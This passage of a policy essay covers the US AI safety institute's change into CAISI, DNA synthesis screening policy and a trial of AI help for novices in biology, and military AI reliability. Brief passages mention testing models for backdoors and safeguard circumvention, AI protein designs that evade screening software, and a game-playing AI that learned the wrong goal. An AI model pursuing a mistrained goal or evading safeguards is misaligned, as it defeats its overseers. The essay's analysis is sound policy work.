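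| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" to national security |
| Loss of control | Tests for "system autonomy" | No mention, apart from covert behavior in adversaries' systems |
| Privacy and civil rights | Tests "as appropriate" | No mention |
| Foreign AI | Published tests covered models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Tests of adversaries' models for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and studies of how many people adopt them |
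| American companies | Voluntary testing agreements | Voluntary testing agreements |
| Standards | Guidelines on safety and security, and ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Voluntary standards and guidelines, with an emphasis on security |
| Other countries | An international network of safety institutes | Resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and US dominance of AI standards |
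| Other federal agencies | A joint taskforce on national security testing | Joint testing with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |

American companies had no obligations to the institute before the change and none to CAISI afterwards. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government, which OpenAI had asked for in March when it proposed a single "front door" for companies. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) took this role as evidence that officials now preferred speed to scrutiny. It is weak evidence, since Biden's memorandum had already given the institute the same role.

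The larger changes were to the institute's international role. It had worked with its foreign counterparts on common methods, but Lutnick wanted CAISI to protect American companies from foreign regulators and report on the state of international competition, especially with China.

The treatment of bias is also odd. CAISI was instructed to look for foreign political influence in Chinese models, but not to find out whether American models treat some groups of people worse than others. Both tasks concern slant in a model's answers, but only the first counted as a security problem.

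### CAISI's work since 2025

Within four months of gaining its new authority over foreign models, CAISI used it to publish an evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. The testers found the problem with malicious instructions that Remler later cited. They also compared performance and cost, and checked how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. Lutnick used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. In March, Brookings had described a private firm's security tests of DeepSeek's R1 model as a public service because they warned businesses to take extra precautions. Government tests can provide the same service, but they are less persuasive when the office that runs them also has orders to promote American dominance.

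CAISI kept and enlarged the institute's main link to the security agencies, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute set it up in November 2024. Its first members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests together and to attack models to find weaknesses, in fields from nuclear security to conventional weapons. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce had always dealt with national security, so it needed no new justification when the administration changed.

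In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the government would be able to evaluate the companies' models before release and do joint research with them on AI security. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. The new agreements brought the number of announced partners from two to five, though the real increase was smaller because xAI already had an agreement.

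The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering checking new models before their release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* pointed out that companies were again submitting models to a government office for review, as they had under Biden. Voluntary testing under Trump closely resembled Biden's and included more companies, but it lacked Biden's legal requirement to report test results.

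The office struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days, which Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, described as a change of plan. His successor, former Energy Department official Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a Commerce official said everyone had understood the appointment as temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. By November it had not named one, and the head of NIST was doing both jobs.

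CAISI also stopped publishing its findings. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told it to pause its public reports on models while they implemented a new executive order on frontier AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and added that officials were increasingly worried about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports.

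In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the halt was still in place. It cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. By then the office had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

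Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute received and less than Alexander's estimate for Apollo Research, a single testing nonprofit. A former adviser recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that the staff had always been very small. Stanford University had lent him to the institute and paid his salary.

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, but Congress would have to vote separately to provide the money. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thought that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because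 nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

### Harms outside the mandate

Critics of the security framing often cite the renaming as proof that the framing neglects non-security harms. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that this neglect began well before Trump returned to office. It says fears of human extinction took over the debate in 2023 and drew attention away from people already hurt by faulty or discriminatory AI systems. In its view, officials could have enforced existing laws on those people's behalf, but most safety work was voluntary and depended on the companies' help, including the AI Safety Institute's work with Anthropic and the data company Scale AI.

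AI Now argues that this left little opposition to the next change. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but within fifteen months the company was lobbying against a modest California safety bill. Trump then argued that regulation would lead the United States to lose an arms race. AI Now also blames the Biden administration, which had recast a project to give academics computing power as a contribution to national competitiveness. By this reasoning, the safety institute contributed to the narrowing that later changed it.

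Other groups objected to the list of priorities itself. In July 2025, labor, consumer and environmental organizations issued a short rival to the White House's plan, the People's AI Action Plan, which asked for a policy that put public well-being ahead of the industry's interests. Carvão and colleagues had just analyzed the responses to the White House consultation and found that close to 94% of those from civil society groups emphasized the public interest, responsible AI or safety, while 41% of those from the largest technology companies favored faster development. The respondents were not a cross-section of the public, but their answers show that officials had received many requests for a broader mandate.

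*Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), provides the most detailed evidence on what "safety" leaves out. It examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. A second pass removed papers for which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

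About 11% of the safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva checked the sorting with a second language model. One author then settled 131 disputed labels by hand, keeping the original label 73% of the time.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. Silva defines ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and safety as work on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk, so a paper on racial bias would normally count as ethics. Silva acknowledges the problem and uses some metrics that avoid it. Among 254 papers focused on race, whatever their category, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the others found that safety measures had themselves done harm. For example, filters for toxic language worked badly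 for speakers of African American English, which a tester who checks only whether a model helps with weapons would miss.

The study covers academic papers, not government testing, and its dates make it hard to blame the security framing for the narrowness of safety research. The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, before the institute changed its name. The share mentioning harm to people was already 10.6% in 2020–2022 and barely changed afterwards. Research on weapons had not crowded out research on discrimination either, since dangerous-capability tests, biological risk, scheming and control together made up just 28 papers. Most of the rest dealt with the inner workings of models, attacks on them and ways to train them. Safety research was narrow for other reasons, and it included little work on discrimination that the security framing could have displaced.

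In late 2024, the AI Safety Institute published tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, but not discrimination or privacy. For the Anthropic model, they also covered how easily users could get around its safeguards. So when the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, the country mainly lost a promise to work on individual rights, rather than existing work. The promise still had some value because the institute was new and its parent agency, NIST, knew how to do such work. Since 2017, NIST has tested facial recognition software and ranked it by how accurately it identifies people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. An institute with a broader mission could have done the same for chatbots that screen job applicants.

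### Would a broader institute have survived?

Defenders of the narrower mandate can reply that the institute would probably have been closed without it. Officials were reviewing Biden-era AI policy on Trump's orders, and an office with "safety" in its name and civil rights among its duties would have been an easy target. Five companies now let the government test their models, which they could not do if the office had closed.

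The timing only partly supports this reply. The institute avoided the layoffs of early 2025 under its old name, three months before Lutnick narrowed its mandate, and none of the reasons Axios gave for this depended on dropping civil rights. But the review was still underway. By June, an institute that had refused to change might have faced a second threat with fewer defenders, and no evidence can show how that would have ended.

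Obernolte tried to establish and fund the institute in 2024, when it still had "safety" in its name, so at least one influential Republican in Congress supported it before the name changed. That attempt failed, but his 2026 bill, which had "security" in its title, won every vote in committee. The new name may have helped, though by then models had also become much more capable, which gave lawmakers more to worry about.

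NIST's consortium is evidence against the claim that officials would have closed any body with a focus broader than national security. The consortium brings together companies, universities and other outside groups, and it too dropped "safety" from its name. But when it restarted in May 2026, its six working groups included one on risks and impacts and another on the bias and limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop. "Bias" may mean the political kind that the administration dislikes, but the White House apparently still allowed NIST to study harms beyond national security. However, these groups write guidance with volunteers and do not test frontier models before release.

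The American center's narrower mandate did not bring it much money. Britain's institute also narrowed its mandate, dropping work on bias and adding "security" to its name, yet it has eight times the budget. The American center's small budget is therefore due more to decisions in Washington than to the security framing.

Officials could defend the halt in publication on security grounds by pointing to models that might help attackers. They would have struggled to use that reason to withhold a study of discrimination in hiring. Without public reports, outsiders cannot judge whether CAISI's tests are any good or whether companies act on them. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could now soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will finally bring the office more money.

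## Biosecurity: an AI risk that both administrations accepted

Biden's 2023 order and Howard Lutnick's June 2025 instructions to CAISI both named biological weapons among the dangers of AI. In July 2025, the White House wrote in its AI Action Plan that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", according to the text in AGORA.

Biological weapons fit a security framing unusually well. A bioterrorist is an obvious enemy, and the government already employs people to prevent biological attacks. In 2009, officials drafted their first guidance for companies that sell DNA. The draft advised sellers to report suspicions they couldn't resolve to the nearest FBI coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026), a history by RAND researchers. An attacker with a design on a computer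 also still needs physical material, which a company may have to supply.

The COVID pandemic and intelligence reports about foreign weapons programmes also made officials more receptive, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. They count three federal actions on DNA screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 from 2022 onward. Their count includes letters, reports and bills that never passed, so it shows growing interest rather than results.

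Unlike most of the requests the administration ignored in the Action Plan, DNA screening also costs AI companies almost nothing, because DNA sellers and their customers do the work.

### Who checks the orders

Biologists routinely order synthetic DNA online, and some make their own with a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that prints DNA in the laboratory. Suppliers that screen orders check who the customer is and whether the sequence resembles one that contributes to disease or toxicity. Software usually makes the comparison. Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, a human expert then reviews any match and can accept the order, look further into the customer, or refuse the sale.

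Large suppliers began screening in the late 2000s, partly to protect their reputations, but smaller ones still screened inconsistently in 2024. Screening is less consistent abroad. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide had screening that outsiders could identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it.

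The biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. But it also wants public information about screening to stay vague enough that an attacker can't tell which supplier would let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). This secrecy is sensible, though it makes progress toward the 80% hard for outsiders to measure.

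### From Biden's framework to Trump's

The government published its first guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010 and a broader version in 2023, but both were voluntary. Biden's AI order told agencies to make screening a condition of research funding. OSTP, the White House science office, presented the resulting rules in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) as a way to manage the risks of AI. Scientists with federal money would have to buy from suppliers that screened, but suppliers could simply state that they met the requirements. Biden had told NIST to write technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security to develop ways of testing the screening. Neither agency had finished when Trump revoked the order.

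The first funding requirements were due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. It gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace Biden's framework, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Trump also wanted stronger enforcement and a way to oversee research that receives no federal funding. Such research makes up an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens.

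The administration wanted tougher screening, but it began by suspending the only federal requirement, and the replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, the health department's preparedness office posted a notice, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. RAND's *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* concluded that Trump's order had countermanded the funding requirements and left the way forward uncertain.

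The AI Action Plan repeated the promise in July 2025. It called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" and a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. Its enforcement is much stronger than that of Biden's framework, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. A university that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The table compares the two policies, with lengths in nucleotides, the individual letters of the genetic code.

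| | Biden's framework, 2024 | Trump's policy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from screened suppliers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Use of a screening service that NIST has verified, and a place on a public list |
| Minimum length screened | 200, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 |
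| Benchtop machines | Checks on buyers | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized |
| Records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Full effect | October 2026 | October 2027 |

By December 2026, the administration had written the enforceable rule that the Action Plan promised but had not yet put it fully into force. NIST still had to write the standards and verify the screeners, and its duties depended on available funding. *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a CITI Program guide published on 30 November, was still advising research institutions on how to prepare. The policy also requires suppliers to report flagged orders to federal authorities, whereas the Action Plan described an exchange between suppliers. CAISI could still test models for biological risks, though it had stopped publishing its findings.

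### The customers left out

The policy does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and this is its largest gap. A supplier that also sells to federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to customers without federal funding has little reason to pay for screening.

This limit is awkward for a policy meant to stop terrorists, because federally funded scientists are not the most likely attackers. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the policy but hoped it would push suppliers to screen all their customers, because that would make things harder for a skilled person acting alone. Science published his comments, and *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) repeated them in a Chinese account of the Science story. Esvelt also worried about buyers who split their purchases among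 suppliers.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out in the same story that the policy applies only in the United States, and that it encourages but does not require manufacturers to take back older benchtop machines. According to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

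Only Congress can extend the screening duty to everyone. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced what Mehta and Hopkins describe as the first bipartisan bill to require screening by private companies. The House has its own bipartisan bill. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Trump had just easily set aside his predecessor's framework, and a law would also be harder for a later president to undo.

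### Who asked for screening

Biosecurity specialists had asked for mandatory screening long before safety advocates needed arguments for a Republican administration. Gronvall testified in 2021 for a Maryland bill that would have required suppliers to get certified. It failed after a state technology trade group objected that regulation should be federal, not a patchwork of state laws. Many DNA companies now support a federal requirement, and Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed bills based on Biden's framework. They have a commercial reason to, because a company that pays for screening has to compete with others that don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so officials have to take care that the rules don't entrench the large suppliers.

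AI policy groups joined this campaign. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised Trump's order in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and asked officials to press Congress to cover buyers without federal funding. Sentinel Bio published its strategy for DNA security with the think tank IFP. In June 2026, researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Days later, WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* (2026) reported that leaders at four of the largest AI companies supported DNA screening, a rule that would apply to another industry.

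Advocates of screening could also appeal to dominance politics without changing what they asked for. The conservative American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that mandatory screening would give compliant companies an advantage and shut others out of the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins similarly argue that foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to American customers, who buy perhaps 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA.

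The AI argument's contribution is hard to measure. Members of Congress from both parties introduced screening bills in July 2023, before Biden's AI order, and Trump's order dealt with biological research as a whole. The AI argument did get screening into Biden's AI order and Trump's AI plan, which gave policymakers a new reason to listen to biosecurity specialists. But so many groups were asking for the same thing that the outcome can't be credited to safety advocates alone.

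Screening also did little to intensify the race with China, because an American official can want Chinese companies to screen well without wanting the United States to build AI faster. Calls for tighter controls did follow when federal agents found an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas run by Chinese nationals, and mistrust between the two countries makes it harder to share warnings about suspicious customers. But BGI, one of China's largest suppliers, belongs to the industry consortium and says it follows the consortium's screening rules.

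### A trial with 153 novices

The case for screening is older than modern AI. Until recently, most of the evidence on the separate question of whether AI makes an attack more likely came from written tests. Frontier models outperform experts on some questions about laboratory methods, but a person who gets good advice may still fail in the lab.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this problem, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group, of 76, could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using the models before learning which group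 they were in.

The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks.

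Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was larger, and significant, among people who attended at least 35 sessions. AI users also got further on average. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, they found that a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached each of 21 steps.

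Part of the explanation seems to be that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for some work but often made mistakes when a task required exact materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

These results are good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots could turn most novices into capable virologists. They are much weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people finished. The main result is compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase. If AI had doubled the rate, about ten people in the AI group would have finished against five in the other, and a gap that size could still be due to chance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues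 also combined the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and a modest reduction in success.

### Why later models need their own tests

The trial ended in August 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. A later model that makes fewer mistakes about materials could remove one of the obstacles that stopped participants, and people are getting better at using AI. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, teams, or people with more than eight weeks. On the other hand, real attackers would have to find their own laboratory, and most would face the safety filters that Hong and colleagues had removed. The old trial therefore can't show whether a new one would find a larger effect or none.

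Companies have to decide on safeguards before such trials exist. They promise stricter precautions once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and they judge for themselves whether it has. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached its lower threshold, which covers help with chemical or biological weapons that are not novel. In November, Anthropic judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the company's tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

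These judgments don't contradict the trial, because they concern later models and because a company may tighten its safeguards when it can't rule a danger out, even if it hasn't shown that novices succeed more often. But they are a company's assessments of its own products, and outsiders can't compare them with CAISI's unpublished findings.

AI could also help an attacker get past the screening. In a 2025 paper in Science, Wittmann and colleagues found that AI protein-design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that suppliers' software did not reliably catch. WinBuzzer reports that researchers also developed software updates that improved detection. The finding is more direct evidence than the novice trial that AI changes what screeners need to do, though a design that escapes the software isn't necessarily a working weapon. NIST is developing tests that check what a sequence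 does as well as whether it is on a list, which should make the screening harder to evade.

### Is the attention out of proportion?

When the government issued its 2010 guidance, some skeptics argued that bioterrorism depended less on cheap DNA and published sequences than on practical skill, which people learn by working in a laboratory and cannot easily write down. The novice trial gives this argument some support, since most participants failed even though they had a laboratory and the internet, and half also had AI. Critics can also argue, as the AI Now Institute does, that faulty and discriminatory AI systems have already hurt people. They can add that the evidence for the biological danger still comes largely from tests and forecasts. On this view, officials chose biosecurity because it was politically convenient, not because it had the strongest evidence.

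Advocates reply that waiting for proof could be disastrous. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, accepts that policy should not rest "solely on speculative fears". But it argues that a wait-and-see approach is inadequate for many AI risks because safeguards take time to build. For example, the White House took 18 months to write the screening policy and allowed almost another year to phase it in, and frontier models can change a great deal in that time.

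How persuasive this is depends on the chance of an attack without AI, which the trial did not measure. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an engineered pandemic would kill ten million people and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. If AI made it 1.4 times as likely, the expected toll would rise by 4,000 deaths a year. If the starting chance were 0.001%, the rise would be 40. The trial also measured success at a laboratory task rather than in an attack, so the true multiplier could be quite different.

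They might still agree on DNA screening, which would guard against an attacker who had never used a chatbot. The weak evidence that AI models add to the danger matters more for policies that restrict the models themselves, such as the Future of Life Institute's proposed export controls on models that could help terrorists. Those policies would also restrict legitimate research, so their supporters need better evidence.

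Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's uses in defense deserve at least as much attention as the threats. Gronvall called screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks, as screening for malicious buyers would not. Mehta and Hopkins report that cuts to staff and budgets had stalled important biosecurity work at the health department. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes an administration that feared AI-enabled attacks and was reviving work it had earlier cut.

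## Reliability: critics of the safety movement make their own security argument

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute worry that AI models aren't good enough for the work the US military gives them. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, published in April 2025, they argue that AI companies and safety organizations have weakened the standards that keep dangerous machinery reliable, and that this makes the United States less secure.

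### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the level above which somebody has to act on a risk and below which people may accept it. It depends on a society's risk tolerance, or how much harm people will put up with in return for a technology's benefits. Khlaaf and West take these ideas from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr thought engineers should calculate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, and society should decide whether to accept the risk. He saw it as a sign of autocracy when technical experts made that decision themselves.

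The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, adopted a goal of this kind. It says the risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living near the plant should be no more than 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the limit is one in two million a year. The goal was set in a policy statement, not a regulation, but it influenced later regulatory decisions.

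Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers grade each hazard by its severity and probability. According to a presentation from NDIA, a defense industry association, "improbable" means a chance of less than one in a million. For equipment that has to prevent an accident, such as an emergency shutdown system, engineers often use safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often the equipment may fail when needed.

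### How many tests would a language model need?

Suppose a military unit uses a language model to check whether each proposed target is a hospital or school, and the government will tolerate one wrong answer in 1,000. Each check is a "demand", an occasion on which the system has to work. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that in the 2026 campaign against Iran, American forces used Anthropic's Claude within the Maven targeting platform to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At that pace, the tolerable rate would allow about one wrong answer a day.

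A model with an error rate of one in 1,000 has a 0.999 chance of passing any one test and a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing *n* tests in a row. That chance drops below 1% at 4,603 tests. A tester who sees 4,603 correct answers in a row can therefore be 99% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. The same calculation gives the number of tests required for each safety integrity level.

| Level | Highest failure rate allowed | Tests without a failure, for 99% confidence |
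|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 44 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 459 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 |

Engineers have applied this method to a real reactor. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a utility that volunteered to put its software-based shutdown system through 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. The target of one failure in 1,000 was fairly modest because the reactor also had a simple backup system that used no software. Littlewood and Wright also calculate that if the software fails on the 1,000th test, engineers have to fix the fault and then run 5,635 more tests without a failure. This is more than the original number because an early failure suggests that the software is poor.

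A language model could answer 4,603 questions quickly, but the calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that testers can tell right answers from wrong ones, and that one result doesn't affect the next. The utility had a simulator that produced realistic emergencies. Simulating a war in which an enemy is trying to fool the system would be much harder. Developers also release new versions every few months, and old results may not apply to them.

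An average error rate can also hide situations in which a model nearly always fails. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models thousands of variations on the same school arithmetic problems. On one problem, about 82% of one model's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. An enemy who found a similar weakness in a targeting system could exploit it repeatedly, even if the system's average error rate was low. Because errors clustered in this way, Kim and colleagues could concentrate on the inputs most likely to cause them, and needed up to 156 times fewer tests for an equally precise estimate of the error rate. But they knew the right answers in advance, and military testers often won't.

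An unreliable model can still be part of a reliable system. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated plain English into a formal engineering language. Only 51% of their first attempts passed an automatic check, but after software sent the errors back for correction, all 604 cases eventually passed. Having no failures in 604 cases shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. The check also tested only whether the output followed the language's rules, which is much easier to automate than checking whether a building is a hospital.

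### How Khlaaf and West think standards slipped

Governments have not agreed on risk thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organizations filled the gap by borrowing engineers' terms and redefining them, a practice the two call "safety revisionism".

Their best example is the safety case, an engineering term for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers set the safety threshold first, and the safety case must then show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's safety framework reversed this order by using a safety case to set the threshold. AI companies also proposed to argue that their models would not, on their own, undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe, but gave no acceptable probability for either. Without a number or a clear definition of "catastrophe", an outsider can't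 tell whether a model has passed.

Khlaaf and West think that talk of an arms race and talk of existential risk both help justify using such models in war. If AI will decide the contest with China, delaying its use seems more dangerous than making mistakes with it. Warnings about extremely powerful AI can make current models look more capable than they are, and they draw attention away from the models' ordinary mistakes. These warnings also make safety easier to dismiss. When Vice President Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, he said that "reliable power plants" would help win the AI future. Khlaaf and West point out that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

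They expect lower standards to harm American security by giving commanders bad advice and adversaries new ways to attack, such as tampering with the data or commercial software behind a military model. Mistakes also accumulate when one AI system's output feeds another, a danger Khlaaf returned to in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026). If three systems in a row are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

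One of the critics' main examples is the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate such models for defense. It tested general capabilities instead of applying established safety methods, and its work led to a new office for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Meanwhile, the Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

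Later events support the claim that the Pentagon was putting speed ahead of testing. Kane and Chaudhry report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025. In January 2026, the department required its staff to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. In Army tests in 2024, the latest with public figures, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

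The evidence that existential-risk talk caused this is much weaker. One of the articles that Khlaaf and West cite for the arms-race argument is the TIME op-ed in which Hendrycks and Schmidt presented their deterrence plan, which warned against a bid for dominance. Hegseth's preference for speed over perfect alignment also went against what safety advocates had asked for. The argument fits AI companies better, since some of them warned about AI's dangers while selling it to the military. Khlaaf and West call both companies and safety groups "AI technologists", which blurs the difference between a company with a defense contract and a campaign group that wants to regulate it.

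### Two arguments from national security

Both camps say that careless use of AI will leave the United States exposed to its enemies, but they worry about different dangers. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for policymakers, lists large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation through synthetic media, and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Most of these dangers come from models that work well, whereas Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with unreliable ones, such as a model that mistranslates an intercepted message and helps to select the wrong target.

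Khlaaf and West want legislatures, courts and civil society to decide how many deaths are acceptable and in what circumstances, and want engineers only to measure the risk. AI companies mostly set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Some safety advocates are closer to Khlaaf and West than to the companies on this point, because groups such as ControlAI have asked Congress for an independent regulator.

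Safety advocates mostly want to restrict or test what developers build and limit whom they supply. Khlaaf and West instead want the Pentagon to apply its existing standards to each military use and reject systems that fail. But they do not propose an acceptable failure rate for target identification, and they concede that agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades. One of the existing standards, MIL-STD-882E, also lacked guidance on AI, according to a 2023 NDIA presentation, though a revision was underway.

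Khlaaf and West run some of the same risks as the advocates they criticize. They dispute the idea of an AI arms race but also warn that weak standards could put the United States at a disadvantage against China. An official who agrees might simply buy better-tested weapons. Their argument also leaves little room for concerns about bias, jobs or privacy, and they treat personal data mainly as something an adversary could exploit. If models become reliable enough, the reliability objection will no longer apply, though Khlaaf and West would still have an objection based on the laws of war, which restrict whom even an accurate weapon may kill.

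### Replies from people worried about catastrophe

The best reply is that misalignment, in which a model pursues the wrong goal, is a different problem from unreliability. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) gives the example of a game-playing AI trained to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so the AI learned to move right. When researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it. It could have passed all 4,603 tests with the coin in the usual place, and more skill would only have helped it move right more efficiently.

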